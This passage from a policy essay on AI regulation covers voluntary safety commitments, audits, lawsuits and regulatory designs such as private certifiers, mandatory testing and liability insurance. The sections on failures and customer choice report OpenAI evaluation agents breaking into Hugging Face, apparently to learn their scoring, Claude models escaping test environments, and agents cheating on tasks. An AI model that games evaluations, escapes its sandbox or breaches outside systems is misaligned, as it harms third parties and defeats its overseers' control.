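| An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response | First compliance review by January 31, 2027 | What the public will learn |

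The last date is less firm than the others because the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to measure compliance.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she warns that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Schellman sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does have the gap she describes. The Illinois act is stricter about conflicts of interest, but the accord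 could produce audits much sooner.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six signatories of the new accord, all but xAI, had made similar promises before. They were among 16 companies that gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations.

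In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had passed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. This is somewhat encouraging, since they were also the companies building the most capable models.

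Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. Across three tests per company, they earned about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

The study measures how much public evidence there was that companies kept their commitments, and there was very little on weight security. A company that scored zero there may still have protected its weights, since companies have a commercial reason to guard them and a reason to hide their methods from thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have honored the other seven privately and still scored badly. Some of the companies also hardly develop models at all.

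The 2023 promises were also narrow. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it required almost nothing of a company that stayed behind the frontier. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much the promises had changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway still gets a full score for testing them. They recommended precise wording and a public report from each company six months after it signs. The new accord has dates, which the 2023 version lacked, but it does not include such a report.

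The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre runs, publishes a newer scorecard. Seven experts graded nine companies for its summer 2026 index, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. But the experts gave the industry as a whole a failing grade for its preparations for "existential" threats, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported. They also found that companies had reversed some of their own red lines, including bans on military work. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described this as quietly backing away from safety protocols.

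The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades are expert judgements rather than counts of passed tests. The grades also cover matters on which reasonable people differ for other reasons, such as Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", which the panel criticised but which have little to do with whether Anthropic could prevent a model from escaping. The reversals are stronger evidence, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. Companies can become less careful without breaking any promises if they change the promises first.

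### Precautions, and how many were voluntary

Companies sometimes accept constraints that no law imposes. On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused product launches and let evaluators work inside the company.

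Anthropic's revenue averaged about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026. If the new model would raise revenue by a fifth, delaying its release by six weeks would lose the company roughly $750 million. That is a substantial sacrifice, although it was partly in Anthropic's own interest, since stolen weights would have hurt the company as well as the public. The evidence comes from Amodei himself, who gave it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

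Anthropic's other new precaution shows how competition limits what a company will do alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. It would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to wait too. The difference roughly fits the argument about external costs and racing, but Anthropic calls the 14-day wait experimental and may extend it.

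In September, Altman said OpenAI would also delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, however, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was not giving up much money.

Some apparently voluntary precautions were not voluntary. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Published safety reports are also hard to interpret, because legal duties took effect in the EU and then in California from August 2025 onward. A company that has published a report since then may have done so out of conscience, for marketing or on its lawyers' advice.

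The record before 2025 is a better test of voluntary behaviour than the later record, so the 2023 commitments are more informative than their age suggests. Even before 2025, a Biden executive order had imposed some requirements. Researchers also can't compare regulated developers with similar unregulated ones, as they did with French companies just above and below 50 employees, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell much the same models in Europe, California and Texas. If these companies became more careful in 2026, the reason could be new laws, lawsuits, pressure from customers or alarm at what their own models had done.

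### Failures and who reports them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot".

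The agents' behaviour may have surprised OpenAI, but the *New York Times* reported in September that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. According to Duball's summary of the report, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is accurate, employees saw the danger, but commercial pressure prevailed over their concerns. Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI severely, given the valuation it was seeking two months after the attack, though the company might have been worth even more without the incident.

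Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, as Mascellino notes. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, and an honest one will report more of what it finds. A company with no reported incidents may have safe models, poor monitoring or lawyers who advise against disclosure.

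Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

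The understatement was serious because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-accelerated progress as a reason for concern and sets a threshold for it. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed. Outsiders know about the understatement only because Anthropic gave METR access. Other companies' reports may contain worse errors that no one has had the chance to find. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said publication could help other developers speed up.

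No frontier model has yet caused a pandemic or comparable disaster, and market advocates can fairly say that many past warnings about AI came to nothing. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Even if the risk had been 20% every year, there would be a 41% chance of four years passing without one (0.8^4).

### Whether customers reward safer models

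Competition can make AI safer only if customers can tell which models are safe and prefer to buy them. Customers have had better information since December 2026, when Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its comparisons measures how often agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
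|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the two lowest cheating rates and had the largest shares of business subscriptions in June, but this is weak support for the market advocates. The three models with the lowest rates are also among the most capable on sale, so a customer who cared nothing about safety would probably choose one of them anyway. The subscription figures are also older than the tracker. A better test would be to find two models with similar abilities and prices but very different cheating rates, and see whether customers move to the safer one now that the rates are public.

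A developer's reputation is not a reliable guide to how much a particular model cheats, since Google's two models differ almost eightfold. If many customers keep using the worse one because it is fast or cheap, they value speed or price more than avoiding the cheating.

OpenAI's model cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, five months after the company's agents attacked another company, apparently to learn about their scores. OpenAI may have fixed the problem to win back customers' trust, which is how reputation is supposed to work, but it was also facing lawsuits and government attention. Gray Swan's scenarios also may not resemble the evaluation in which the July attack began.

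Customers have much less reason to leave over harm to outsiders than over cheating, so even clear proof that they avoid models that cheat would not show that competition protects outsiders. These percentages also don't measure risks to outsiders, such as how readily a model would help someone attack a hospital.

### Courts as a backstop

Market advocates expect lawsuits to deal with harms that customers do not prevent, and suits against OpenAI are now testing that expectation. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.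 OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

These cases mostly concern people who used the product. California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns a harm closer to those that worry supporters of regulation. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The internal warnings reported in September could matter a great deal to that claim if the court admits them as evidence.

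Large cases of this kind take years. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and most states settled with them in November 1998. The Google search case, which the Justice Department filed in October 2020, took almost four years to reach a ruling. At that pace, California's case would end in about 2030. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, so a court may spend years judging precautions for models that nobody uses any more. Before a suit ends, however, a judge can order a company to stop a practice, and plaintiffs can demand internal documents that no voluntary scheme would reveal.

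Delay weakens deterrence less than doubts about proof do. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 billion judgment four years from now is equivalent to paying $68 billion today. But after a cyberattack or an epidemic, victims may not know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. If the company sees only a 30% chance that courts will hold it liable, that amount falls to about $20 billion. Both figures assume that the company could pay the judgment.

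Companies take the risk of litigation seriously. According to Duball, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", though companies routinely list such risks because investors can sue over ones they omit. Strict liability would make victims' cases easier because they would not have to prove carelessness. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cautions that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last could happen because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

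A private class action over the Hugging Face attack shows how general law and AI-specific rules can work together. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against unauthorised computer access. They also cite the state's new transparency act to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. If the court agrees, the act will make it easier to win damages under the computer-access law, even though the act's own fines are low.

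## Ways to regulate AI with less risk of capture

Under a purely voluntary system, developers set and check their own standards. A government agency could take over the checking, but it would depend heavily on those developers for information. Several people have therefore proposed giving the job to others, such as private certifiers, independent evaluators or insurers. Developers could capture these checkers too, so it helps to compare the designs on the same four points.

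| Design | Who writes the standard | Who pays the checker | Who can sell frontier models | What happens if the checker is lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private governance | Private certifiers licensed by the government | Private sources, such as developers or donors | Anyone, but only certified developers get legal protection | It can lose its licence, and its clients their protection |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets outcomes, and private regulators choose the methods | Developers | Any developer that buys oversight | It can lose its licence |
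| Mandatory testing (Anthropic's framework) | The government names the risks, and each developer writes a safety plan | Developers, a common fund or the government | Anyone, until an agency or court intervenes | The agency can reject its work |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body, at first in consultation with the leading developers | Mostly the industry | Eventually, only developers whose models pass | Federal overseers have to notice and step in |
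| Liability and compulsory insurance | Courts and insurers | Developers, through premiums | Any developer that can get insurance | The insurer loses money, up to the limit of the policy |

### Private governance

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for damages over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used one of those models to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients could not sue the developer. They could still sue if the model had escaped during the developer's own testing, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

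Ball wants several bodies because he thinks a single regulator's rules tend to grow more complicated and expensive. Competing bodies could try different methods, and one might specialise in open-weight models. Joining is voluntary, so a start-up that could not afford certification could still sell its models. It would face lawsuits that its certified rivals did not, but this is a milder barrier to entry than a licensing requirement.

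Certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. Victor Bennett and colleagues found this in a 2013 study of vehicle emissions tests in New York, where private garages do the testing and drivers choose the garage. Garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

Ball anticipates the problem by letting the commission revoke the licence of a private body that behaves negligently. Every developer that body certified then loses its legal protection, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones.

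The threat of revocation may not be strong enough to deter developers from choosing a lenient body. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year and the legal protection is worth $1 billion. The developer will choose the lenient body unless doing so raises its yearly chance of losing the protection by more than two percentage points. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument for serious misconduct.

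Victims of misuse would also bear losses that a court might otherwise have made the developer pay. Ball offers milder versions, in which the protection could end above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or courts could presume that a certified developer was careful unless victims prove otherwise. The damage limit would answer much of the objection from supporters of regulation, because developers would remain liable for the catastrophes that worry those supporters most.

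California lawmakers have tried to turn a similar idea into law with SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. As first proposed, it made certification a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An analysis for the California Legislature lists both the state Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the bill's opponents.

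The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 has no such defence. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier, and without the original defence developers have much less reason to do so. The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier, so there are no results to judge yet.

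Other states have been more tentative. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, while Virginia ordered a study, according to Fathom (2026).

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes making private oversight compulsory. It argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that industry bodies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Governments would therefore set limits, such as the highest acceptable rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions. Private regulators would compete to find the best way to keep the bank within that limit, for instance by automatically sampling its transactions.

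An earlier version of the proposal, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that the government should set how well all private regulators must achieve the public goal, and that they should compete only on other things, such as cost. This is sensible if the government can tell when a regulator falls short, but if it can't, the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least.

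A government can measure fraud every month, but catastrophes may be too rare to show whether a private regulator is doing its job. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator would have about a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one about a 90% chance. The government would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and it might need the developers' help to design the tests.

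Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every situation. It looks most promising for common harms that officials can count. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be among the companies choosing a regulator.

### Mandatory testing on the aviation model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory tests by a qualified third party. The tester could be a government agency or, as in a regulatory market, a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

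Amodei concedes much of the market advocates' argument about knowledge. He thinks detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He writes that Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy, and that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work could easily go to things that turn out to matter very little. He believes the dangers are now clear enough to justify binding rules, but would limit the government's power to the four kinds of risk the tests would cover.

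Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, sets out several ways to prevent officials from abusing that power. An agency might be able to act only for specific reasons:

- The developer has not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was biased or unqualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

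The agency could not block a model merely because its staff thought the model was dangerous. It might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, or for an incumbent to persuade officials to hold up a rival.

But they also make the evaluator very important. If a qualified evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the agency may be unable to stop the model. So developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Its suggested remedies include government ratings of evaluators, random assignment of highly rated ones, a common industry fund to pay them, and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can work for a developer. Evaluators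 would see unredacted risk reports and publish their own conclusions.

Good evidence supports some of these remedies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution. AI evaluation is harder because competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke.

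Under Illinois's law, each large developer will hire its own auditor, without random assignment or a common fund. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For AI, such standards barely exist. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), four business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing a bill, but Anthropic also says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Illinois does require developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, so investigators could later find out what an auditor had missed.

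Unlike Ball's proposal, Anthropic's framework would not give developers immunity from lawsuits for complying with the rules, so victims could still sue if both the evaluator and the agency failed.

### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, since the body would need highly paid staff and a great deal of computing power.

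The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That would amount to licensing, although models below the thresholds would be exempt. Amodei would give the government power from the start to block models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

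Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objects that the leading developers would influence the funding, tests and thresholds of the body Hassabis proposes. Under his proposal, the body would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and "eventually" write secret tests of its own. The developers would not formally set the thresholds, but they would fund the people who did and help design the tests on which the thresholds are based.

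An outdated benchmark threshold, like an outdated compute threshold, would catch smaller companies, so incumbents would gain from slow updates without having to ask for a new rule. Hassabis says the body should update its thresholds regularly, but his plan leaves that decision to the body.

FINRA's record is mixed. It bars or suspends hundreds of people in a typical year, so industry funding does not prevent it from enforcing rules. But Tech Trenches describes research by Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctions against investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering.

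FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which must pay its fees to stay in business. If five AI developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget. As long as the scheme was voluntary, any of them could threaten to leave. Compulsory fees set by law would remove that threat, even if the money came from industry.

Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund, to inspect and grade their plants. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that oil companies create something similar. But reactor owners knew that another accident could shut down the whole industry, and a separate federal regulator could still close a plant. Hassabis's body would need a similarly strong government agency behind it.

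Tech Trenches recommends public funding, independent tests from the first day, and fixed rules for updating the thresholds. The first two would cost money, but Hassabis could accept them and keep his central idea of a specialised technical body. Public funding would not address the essay's complaint that a 30-day wait would burden American open-weight developers while foreign ones could publish immediately.

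### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability can give developers a reason to be careful without any official approving their models. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that AI developers face strict liability and be required to carry insurance. Because no company could pay for the worst disasters, he also proposed making developers pay extra when a smaller, related accident occurs.

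Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 trillion in damage, which is an expected cost to society of $500 million. The model also has a 1% chance of causing a related accident that does $100 million in damage. If the accident happens, a court would add $50 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million. Before release, the developer therefore faces expected punitive damages of $500 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe. This gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk of the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for the damage if the catastrophe happened.

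Insurers would also have a better incentive than the other checkers, because an insurer that overlooks a danger may lose its own money.

The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages should fall from $50 billion to $5 billion, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between them. The catastrophe might also come without a smaller accident first. American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 500 times the compensation. Some states, including California, do not let insurance cover punitive damages.

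Insurers might also refuse to take part. A single $50 billion claim would be more than a third of what insurers worldwide pay for natural disasters in a typical year. If the law requires insurance, a developer that no insurer will cover cannot release its model, so insurers would effectively decide who may enter the market. Start-ups with little money and no safety record would probably find it hardest to get cover.

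An AI developer has less reason to worry about liability if it expects the government to rescue it when damage far exceeds its insurance. Japanese law made nuclear reactor owners liable without limit but required them to arrange only ¥120 billion of financial security for each site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The government took control of the plant's owner and kept it in business.

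Ball has other objections to relying on lawsuits. In the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get insurance because the courts had become unpredictable. He also cites estimates that only about half the money paid in these lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Juries could also end up writing the first real safety standards for AI, and lawyers might sue the richest developer instead of the one most at fault.

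These are good reasons not to make liability the only safeguard, but weaker reasons to remove it, since juries would have to invent less of the standard of care themselves if a statute or a competent evaluator had already described it.

### Safeguards for any regulator

Almost any of these designs could include some protections against capture. Carpenter and Moss would rather limit industry influence than abolish the regulator. Wei and colleagues list measures that might work for AI, but warn that their suggestions are preliminary.

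**Expertise inside government.** An agency with its own scientists can rely less on companies' accounts of their models. Britain and the United States have set up AI institutes, and even Ball, who opposes a central regulator, says that by most accounts they recruited able staff. He is less confident that Congress would keep paying for them. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but lacks the money and modern computer systems it needs.

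**Disclosure.** Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would limit industry influence enough. One expected that requiring disclosure of lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Publishing what companies ask for might help more. Within days of its draft bill leaking, Anthropic promised to revise it, whereas critics would have learned almost nothing from a list of its meetings with congressional staff.

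**Limits on changing jobs.** Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But another study found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. A waiting period before changing jobs seems sensible for officials who decide individual cases. A long ban could discourage the engineers an agency most needs from joining, so Wei and colleagues also suggest better pay and working conditions.

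An expiry date can remove a regulator that is no longer needed. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shut at the end of 1984. But expiry dates can also give companies regular opportunities to bargain. The fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews expire every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

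**Exemptions by size** protect small companies from fixed costs, but the French evidence shows that they can also discourage growth. A small developer can also still build a dangerous model.

Wei and colleagues also recommend giving outsiders access before anyone drafts a bill, when its contents are easiest to change. Texas, for example, has a public office that represents policyholders before its insurance regulator. But more consultation would delay rules that already lag behind the technology. Many interviewees also saw no practical remedy for the subtler influence that comes from officials and developers sharing friends, backgrounds and assumptions.

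### Whether the safeguards would last

Market advocates can accept that a law's design is sound in theory and still doubt that it will last, because the companies the law covers will follow every amendment, while most of its supporters will move on to other issues.

Safeguards often disappear before a bill becomes law. According to the Assembly committee, earlier versions of California's SB 53 and of bills on companion chatbots and AI in healthcare required annual independent audits. Legislators removed the requirement from all three. Anthropic suggested in its framework that evaluators be licensed and assigned at random, but under the draft bill it gave Congress four months later, evaluators would have certified themselves.

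Other safeguards weaken after they become law. Shortly before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress let Boeing's employees do more of the government's checking. A threshold can also go out of date if no one updates it. Since 1972 American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. By 2024 the government had still not raised that amount, and inflation had cut it to less than a seventh of its 1972 value, so the rule applied to far more transactions. Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, but its compute threshold would still depend on an agency's yearly review.

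Safeguards do not always erode. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped, and Congress tightened supervision of Boeing after the crashes. Legislators can make a safeguard harder to weaken by writing it into the statute instead of leaving it to an agency. For instance, a law that requires evaluators to be assigned at random gives officials fewer chances to favour a company.

The damage from weakening a regulation also depends on its design. If companies weaken an audit requirement until it is useless, new companies can still enter the market, although the public loses protection and developers waste some money on paperwork. But if a licensing system loses its safeguards, incumbents may keep their licences while rivals wait for approval. The market advocates' objection is therefore much stronger against the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, or against insurance that only a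 few companies can get, than against disclosure and audits.
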